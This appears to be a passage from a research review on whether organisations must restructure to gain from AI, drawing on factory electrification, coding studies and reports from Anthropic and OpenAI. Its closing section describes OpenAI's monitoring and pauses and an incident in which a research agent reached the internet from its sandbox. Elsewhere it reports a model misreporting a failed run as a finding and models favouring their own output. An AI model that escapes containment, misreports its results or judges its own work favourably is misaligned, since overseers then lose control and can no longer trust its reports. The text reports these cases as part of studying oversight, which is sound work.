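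*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) disputes that factories were slow to benefit from electricity. It uses data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Industries that needed a lot of power had most to gain from electricity, which for the first few decades was cheapest near hydroelectric plants. By 1900, labour productivity in these industries was already growing faster in counties near such a plant. By 1920, it had risen about 10% more in those counties than elsewhere, relative to industries that used little power. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries that needed a lot of power also had more capital per worker, a different mix of skills and a wider variety of occupations. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they found the same long lag that David had found.

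On this reading, most factories were slow to reorganize because electricity was not yet worth buying, and those with cheap power reorganized quickly. This seriously weakens the argument, based on David's history, that reorganization takes forty years. It weakens the idea of complements less, because the factories near the dams gained while they were changing their equipment and workforce. Fiszbein and colleagues had only totals for each industry in a county, so some of the rapid change may have come from new factories opening rather than old ones changing.

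### Solow's paradox

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In his book review *We'd better watch out*, the economist Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American output per hour fell from 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists called the combination of rapid innovation and slow growth the productivity paradox.

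One possible explanation, which Triplett (1999) reviews in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, is that there were not yet enough computers to raise productivity noticeably. David reports that computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. He compares the late 1980s with the start of the twentieth century, when factories had only begun to use electric motors.

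Another possibility is that productivity did rise and statisticians missed it. An airline that starts taking telephone reservations at any hour benefits its customers, but the output figures do not include this service. Such errors surely exist, but to explain the whole slowdown, statisticians would have had to miss about two percentage points more growth each year than they did before 1973.

Some of the new equipment also did little because people used it in old ways. Before personal computers, office workers typed at terminals connected to a large central computer. According to David, companies often used personal computers just to replace these terminals, displaying the central computer's output rather than using the new machines' own computing power. Even where people used the new machines more fully, they could spend the time saved on typing a letter on style sheets, backups and fixing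 equipment. David thinks companies tended to start with whatever was easiest for the organization, which improved the look of documents but did little to change how groups worked together.

David does not promise that a slow start will lead to large gains. Firms can spend years on methods that they later abandon, and their spending lowers productivity in the meantime. He also answers critics who say that computers spread too fast for a useful comparison with electricity. The share of factory power that came from motors on the shop floor grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the computer's share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But he warns that such similarities are probably coincidences and do not predict what comes next.

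### Firms that reorganized around computers

National statistics average over firms that used computers well and firms that used them badly. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) compared about 300 large American firms. They asked managers in the mid-1990s how much the firm relied on self-managing teams and how much say workers had over the pace and method of their work. They matched the answers with records of the firms' computers from 1987 to 1994.

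Firms with more computers tended to have more of these practices and more skilled workers. Computers also contributed more to output in firms that had the practices, as the previous section's definition of complements requires. But the survey recorded each firm's organization only once, so it cannot show whether firms reorganized because they had computers or were already organized in a way that made computers useful.

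*Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American firms over eight years. It compared changes within each firm, so firms that were always well run do not distort the result. Over one year, the extra output that came with more computers roughly covered their cost. Over five to seven years, the extra output was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt conclude that firms spent those years on new procedures and training that made the computers more useful. Errors in the records could also explain part of the pattern, because they obscure one-year changes more than seven-year changes.

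After 1995, productivity growth accelerated in America, especially in industries that used computers heavily, but not in Europe. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) asked whether the difference came from operating in America or from American firms themselves. Using records of thousands of British workplaces, they found that workplaces owned by American multinationals got more output from their computers than those owned by other multinationals. A British workplace's computers also became more productive after an American firm took it over, but not after a takeover by a multinational from elsewhere.

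In a separate survey of firms in several European countries, the American advantage was mostly due to how firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people. The takeovers are the best evidence so far against the idea that good firms merely buy more computers, because the workplace stays in the same country and only its owner changes. American buyers may still have been better at picking workplaces that were about to improve.

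### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on two surveys that asked manufacturers about AI in 2017 and 2021. The 2021 survey covers individual plants, and the other data follow about 55,000 firms. AI here means tools such as machine vision for quality control and sales forecasting software, not the language models that came later. About 23% of plants used AI by 2021.

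Plants that used more AI were at first less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controls for many other features of the plant. McElheran and colleagues also estimated the effect using a circumstance related to whether a plant had enough AI expertise. This circumstance pushed some businesses towards AI, and they assumed it affected productivity only through AI use. The resulting estimate was a loss of roughly 44%, which applies only to businesses for which the circumstance determined whether they used AI. Expertise could easily affect productivity in other ways, so the direction of this estimate is more believable than its size.

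From 2017 to 2021, however, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity among younger plants. Firms of all ages that used more AI also added jobs, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only firms that survived, so they omit the losses of any firms that AI helped put out of business. The data also do not show when each firm adopted AI, so it is unclear how long losses lasted after adoption.

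In the J-curve model, the dip comes from mismeasurement, but McElheran and colleagues attribute much of it to real disruption. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and plants bought more robots and shed workers. The dip was deepest at older plants. About half of their productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had been working well, such as regular reviews of performance figures and set procedures for finding the causes of problems. The plants dropped these practices before they had developed other complements to replace them.

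Plants that did not use AI had about 40% higher labour productivity if their firm used it elsewhere, although this estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss. Such spillovers would also make it harder for a lab to compare its own teams, because one team's tools and lessons soon reach the others. How far any of these effects are causal remains unsettled. The abstract of the Census Bureau's version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* refers to "causal evidence", but the abstract of the December 2025 draft does not.

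### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

In several respects, AI labs resemble the factories that adapted quickly. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, whereas the average plant in the 2021 survey was 29 years old. Labs also get the new technology early and cheaply, as a mill beside a dam did. Factories took about 36 years after the first electric motor was installed to get half their power from motors. At Anthropic, Claude was writing almost all the research code less than five years after the company was founded. So the part of David's lag spent waiting for firms to adopt the technology is already over, at least for coding at one lab.

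The rest of the lag comes from rebuilding, which should also be faster. An alignment team is small and mostly has to rebuild software and procedures. AI agents can write much of that software, including harnesses and scoring scripts, whereas electric motors could not help redesign factories. McElheran and colleagues also say that the 44% loss they reported does not describe digitally advanced businesses that were ready to benefit from AI early.

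The history of electricity also gives some support to the idea that a technology's makers learn to use it first. The first large factory with group drive was probably General Electric's plant in Schenectady, which had 43 motors by early 1892. But a maker can also stay with a halfway arrangement for a long time. In 1926, a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes, although most new installations by then had a motor on each machine. He may have been right about those cases. Still, knowing how a motor works was not enough to know how to arrange a factory. Similarly, a researcher who can train a language model does not necessarily know how a hundred agents and ten people should divide their work.

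Labs also face delays from frequent changes in their technology, which factories mostly escaped. A manufacturer that installed motors in 1920 could keep the same layout for years, but a lab gets a new model every few months, and each one may make its existing procedures out of date. Even a lab that can rebuild its tools in a week may have to do so repeatedly. David attributes some of the disappointment with office computers to a milder version of this problem, in which constant software changes kept people from settling into efficient routines.

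The biggest difference between these firms and safety teams is that the firms could measure their output. A mill owner could count the cloth, see that a new layout produced 20% more of it, and tell other owners at the next engineering meeting. An owner who chose badly would eventually notice they were losing money. Every study in this section relies on output that has a market price. Safety research has no market price, so a team cannot find the best way of working simply by trying several and keeping the most productive one.

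The lag is therefore likely to differ between the crisp and the fuzzy parts of alignment research. A lab can see quickly whether a new arrangement works for writing code and running experiments, so months seem a more reasonable guess than decades. We can't use the history of factories to estimate the lag for choosing questions and judging what results mean, because people in factories had nothing comparable to learn. Productivity fell visibly at the older plants that gave up good management practices. But if a lab stopped having researchers read transcripts because agents now summarize them, it would save time immediately, and the loss might not show up in any figure it keeps.

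## Experiments and field studies of AI in programming and research work

There is more evidence about AI's effects on programming than on any other part of alignment research. Damron could only infer that the cotton mills had rearranged their machines, but software teams keep a dated record of every change, including who wrote it, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. These records show where work piles up once AI makes coding faster.

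### METR's trials with individual developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

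Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be wary of self-reported productivity gains.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but its design is still the best of any study in this area. METR randomly chose which tasks developers did with AI, so their enthusiasm for it could not affect the comparison. METR changed only the tool and left each project's standards and division of labour as they were. The slowdown could therefore have come from weak models, from work not yet organised around AI, or from both.

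METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR writes the first result as a speedup of "-18%", where the minus sign means less time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) probably misread the sign, as it describes this result as essentially unchanged from the slowdown in the first trial.

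METR does not trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take four hours each. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, which reduces her total time from 40 hours to 28. If she keeps those four out of the trial, METR will measure no effect. METR concluded that AI from late 2025 probably sped developers up, but the trial could not determine by how much. A lab that asked its alignment researchers to give up AI on randomly chosen tasks would probably have the same problem.

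### A company that ordered twice the output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set engineers a target of using AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI coding tools, so conditions were unusually favourable. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

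The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not raise their count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while coworkers went from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.25 (1.5 divided by 1.2).

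The main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Most of the remaining increase in output reached everyone at once in early 2026, so comparing AI users with non-users cannot show whether AI caused it. For example, AI that reviewed everybody's code could have helped both groups. He et al. therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two other statistical methods gave factors of only about 1.14 and 1.18 for adopting AI, but He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

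Announcing the target had little effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and He and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to accumulated use. If so, developers gain more from AI as they build skill with it over months. However, the average gain levelled off after the first month. It was a factor of 1.32 after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before from the first month on, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have caused this difference, but people who were producing more may also have had more use for AI.

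He et al. examined whether the gap between developers who used AI and those who did not widened after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They found no widening that they could distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the view that better models are enough, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and a new model could have helped them too, through automated review.

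The age of the code made a clearer difference. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of a project's code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. It is also mildly encouraging for alignment teams, to the extent that they write new code for new experiments.

### What happened to code review

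By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle:

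| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month. People either approved almost all the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them at all. The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold.

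The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may catch most of what people used to catch. Human reviewers had already been approving half of all pull requests without comment, so some of the review that disappeared may have added little.

The other possibility is that teams have not noticed the problems yet. They revert a change only after somebody finds a fault, and neither measure captures outages or code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that analyses software teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual output. These trends could have other causes, but they come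 from many teams rather than one well-funded company. Although the flat revert rate is good evidence that quality did not collapse, a smaller decline could have gone unnoticed.

Human review of each AI-written pull request also slowed. After the target was announced, these pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. They did not need more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting for reviewers rather than fixing the code.

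The company's measure, merged pull requests, showed none of this. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. If a company leaves this to its busiest reviewers, their decisions will become its policy without anyone having chosen it.

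### From writing code to software that people use

The number of merged pull requests is a poor measure of whether anyone benefits from them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effects of AI beyond merged pull requests, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing them with non-adopters from the same year would have been misleading because many non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

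The study distinguishes three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone until they finish. Together, they raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by 180%. The effect was much larger on lines of code and much smaller on finished software:

| What the developer produces | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
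|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the economists did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because the agents cannot release software. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

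The way output is counted may also explain some of the narrowing. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release, and AI can write longer code to do the same thing. Developers may also use AI for small projects they never intended to publish.

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing by human work at each later stage. Somebody has to combine the code, review it and decide whether it is ready. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next stage, the constant-elasticity function introduced earlier implies that the output of that next stage grows by

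[θ × A^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one, and ρ depends on the elasticity of substitution as before. The data fit an elasticity of about 0.25 between the earlier stage's output and human effort, so extra code is a very poor substitute for the work that follows.

This estimate can be combined with the earlier formula for people who redistribute their time. Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and half on everything that follows, and θ is also one half. At an elasticity of 0.25, its output would grow by these factors:

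| | Coding is 2.8 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the same hours at each stage | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| People divide their hours as well as possible | 1.52 | 2.52 |

If people keep spending the same hours on each stage, even an infinitely fast coding agent adds almost nothing to the gain they already get. Moving their time to the later stages more than doubles the gain from the agent they already use. The even split is an assumption, though, and a good programmer may not be a good reviewer. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity from how gains shrink between stages and did not test what happens when a team gets more reviewers.

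In their model, a tool that helps at a late stage can raise final output more than a tool that gives a larger boost early on. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain software.

Publishing more software did not lead people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, less at Google and hardly at all at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies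 write for their own use, which includes most of what an AI lab's researchers write.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A different kind of study measures how much of a job a model can do alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The 11 tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

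Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. This does not mean they could save Epoch 65% of the work. The easier requirements may have accounted for much of the score, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. Someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This mistake would have been easy to miss because the code had run and the numbers were real.

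Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

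This last weakness matters for any lab that wants to use AI to make up for its shortage of reviewers. An automated code reviewer can run tests, which give the same result whoever wrote the code. There may be no such test for which finding matters most, and a model that favours its own kind of answer will then approve the wrong one.

However, models can quickly reach the standard a task requires. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. This supports the view that better models will remove some of the need for reorganization, since labs will not have to expand review for work that no longer needs it. The argument is most convincing for tasks like charts, where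 a person can see at a glance whether the result is good enough. The evidence also covers only eleven tasks from one employer, and because the models worked alone, the scores do not show what an Epoch employee could achieve with their help.

### Why none of this measures alignment research

These studies count hours, pull requests, releases, downloads or requirements met. A safety team could also count its finished experiments, but the count would not show whether the experiments' conclusions are true.

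Suppose an agent made the answer-length mistake in the deception project. It cuts a model's replies off before the model would have corrected a false statement, then reports a high rate of deception. An AI reviewer confirms that the code works, and a busy colleague approves it without comment. This would look like a success in data like those of He and colleagues, because nothing crashes, no customer complains and nobody reverts the change.

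*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPx, a benchmark that includes alignment among its 11 domains. GDPx compares models with one another, so it cannot show how much sound work a lab produces with them.

None of these studies deliberately varied the organization. He and colleagues studied a company where automated review reached everyone at about the same time, so they could not separate its effect from that of other changes. Demirer and colleagues inferred that people were the bottleneck, but did not test this by relieving the bottleneck in some teams and comparing them with others. The evidence that complementary organizational changes raise the return on AI is therefore still indirect, even for programming.

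A lab could compare teams' review procedures by planting known errors in some of the teams' results and counting how many each procedure catches. This would work even if nobody knows whether the other results are right. But the lab can only plant errors that someone has already thought of, and agents may make other kinds.

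## What AI labs report about their own research and engineering

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described how AI was changing their own research and engineering. Their accounts are the most direct evidence available, because most automated alignment research would happen at labs like these. But each company chose what to publish, and both wrote much less about alignment than about engineering and the speed of AI progress.

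### Where work piled up at Anthropic

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before it released a first version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It also reports the eightfold rise in merged code from which Kwa estimated researcher uplift. Anthropic says this rise almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

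The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer. At each stage, the models improved and the division of labour changed. Engineers who used to paste Claude's suggestions into an editor now set a goal, give directions and review the result. The effect of the better models cannot be separated from the effect of these new habits using the figures alone.

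Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without correction. On the most open-ended problems, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. A person would normally have taken two or three days. However, another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, so the success rate could include sessions with mistakes that nobody noticed.

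Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the organization, and warns that review could come to limit AI development as a whole. Code review also came under strain at the company He and colleagues studied. Outside engineering, Anthropic employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

Anthropic responded by having Claude automatically review every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs.

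Catching a third of the bugs may also be far from enough to offset the extra code. If bugs per line stay the same and people review each change as carefully as before, eight times as much code would let through eight times as many bugs. A reviewer that caught a third of them would still leave 5.3 times as many as before. It would have to catch seven in eight to keep the number constant.

The test has other limits. It used bugs written by people, and agents may make different mistakes. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may also miss the same mistakes. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, each of which takes someone time to check. The test was possible only because bugs on a website cause incidents, which gave Anthropic a list of known mistakes. An alignment team would need a similar list, but a mistake such as a false conclusion about deception may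 never have caused an incident.

Using AI also has drawbacks that counts of code do not measure. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask one another for small favours, such as help with a script, which also kept them aware of each other's work. They now ask Claude, which is faster. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic selected these remarks, and each comes from a single employee, but they suggest that researchers may need to set aside time to gain the understanding they used to pick up by doing the work themselves.

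### Set goals and open choices

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

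Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result does not mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still striking, but the task is well defined: people choose the goal and the checks in advance, and the score is a measured time.

Anthropic also tested Claude models' judgement, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

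Since Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, these results do not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share p of a researcher's decisions are of the weaker kind, the two results together imply that the model would win in this share of cases:

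0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

The share reaches one half only when p is about 0.68. In other words, the model would match the researcher overall only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions had room for improvement. (The 20% figure is not specific to Mythos Preview, so the true threshold for that model may be somewhat different.)

A lab could benefit from such a model well before that point if it followed the model's advice at the right moments. But Anthropic identified the weak moments afterwards, and a researcher in the middle of a session does not know whether the current moment is one of them. A lab could ask Claude for a suggestion before every major step and let the researcher choose. The gain would then depend on whether researchers recognize a better idea when they see one, and Leike assumed in his original proposal that they do.

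The choice of judge is a further reason for caution, because Epoch AI later found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. In the second set of moments, however, the judge sided with the researcher about four times out of five, which suggests that this bias was not overwhelming.

### How much faster Anthropic's progress became

These gains did not at first make the whole company much faster. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported that the overall acceleration was well short of a doubling and concentrated in execution. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published shortly before Anthropic announced the model, estimated that AI made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times faster at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times faster by the spring. It attributed the rise to more capable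 models, as well as to better tools, new workflows and people moving to work where AI helps more. This supports the view that organizations have to adapt, but it is an outsider's estimate and does not separate the effects of these causes.

Anthropic measures progress with an index that combines many benchmark results. In April, the index was hard to interpret. If the faster period began with Opus 4.5, the index had since grown 1.86 times as fast as before, or 4.28 times as fast if the period began with Opus 4.6. The next model, Opus 4.7, was less capable than Mythos Preview and lay close to the old trend.

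An outside team later examined the question with much better access. From August to October 2026, a small group from METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the results. As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies a good deal with the method:

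| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other labs included | 1.4 |
| The team's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well, so the choice among them adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for why the figure is lower when other labs are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other labs may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

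Brinsa also reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

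Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) built new forecasts on METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that the report implies a 1.7-fold speedup of AI progress from AI alone. By Redwood Research's rough formula, that speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7 if computing power for experiments were held constant. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 from code merged in the spring. Either researcher uplift rose a great deal in a few months, or the formula understates what faster researchers can do, or METR's estimate is too high.

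### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what the missing material contained. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

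The missing evidence on bottlenecks matters most for working out what a lab must change. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether review, computing power or something else came closest to slowing the company down, or what its managers did about it.

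The reason for the redactions is weak evidence that other things matter besides the model. If having the best model were enough, a rival without Anthropic's models would have little use for the redacted details. However, those details may concern training methods rather than how work is organized.

Anthropic also had reason to be careful with these figures because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate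 just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. In early November, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Outside review has also found mistakes in Anthropic's published work. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not agree that the report's evidence established this. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

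Even a correct estimate of Anthropic's pace would be weak evidence about alignment research, because METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. A lab could double its pace on those tasks without producing any additional sound safety work.

### OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

At OpenAI, controlling agents was the process under most strain. Agents and the safeguards for controlling them make each other more useful. A system for stopping runaway agents is of little use if models only answer questions, and agents are more useful to a lab that can safely leave them running.

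On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that the forthcoming model Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for ability in cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

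TechSpot reports that OpenAI also paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. Projects could resume once they met new requirements. For many projects involving Astra, these included isolated networks, fewer privileges and simulated attacks. Such rules can also delay alignment research, because its agents have to run code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI therefore gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to secure environments.

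OpenAI extended its monitoring at the same time. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expects staff to pause the work if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary.

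The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered all of a lab's experiments, the same processors could run only 83% as many. By the Redwood Research formula, this would slow R&D by about 8%, equivalent to losing 29 days a year. The real loss should be smaller because the system covers only the riskiest work.

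Pauses also delay research. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. With the two-week pause in August, that makes about 25 days. If monitoring prevented two such pauses a year, the time saved would nearly offset its overhead, even if it covered everything and before counting any harm it averted. The comparison is rough because the August pause affected only some of OpenAI's work.

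The September incident also exposed a weakness in how OpenAI stopped agents. The agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). By November, OpenAI had built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

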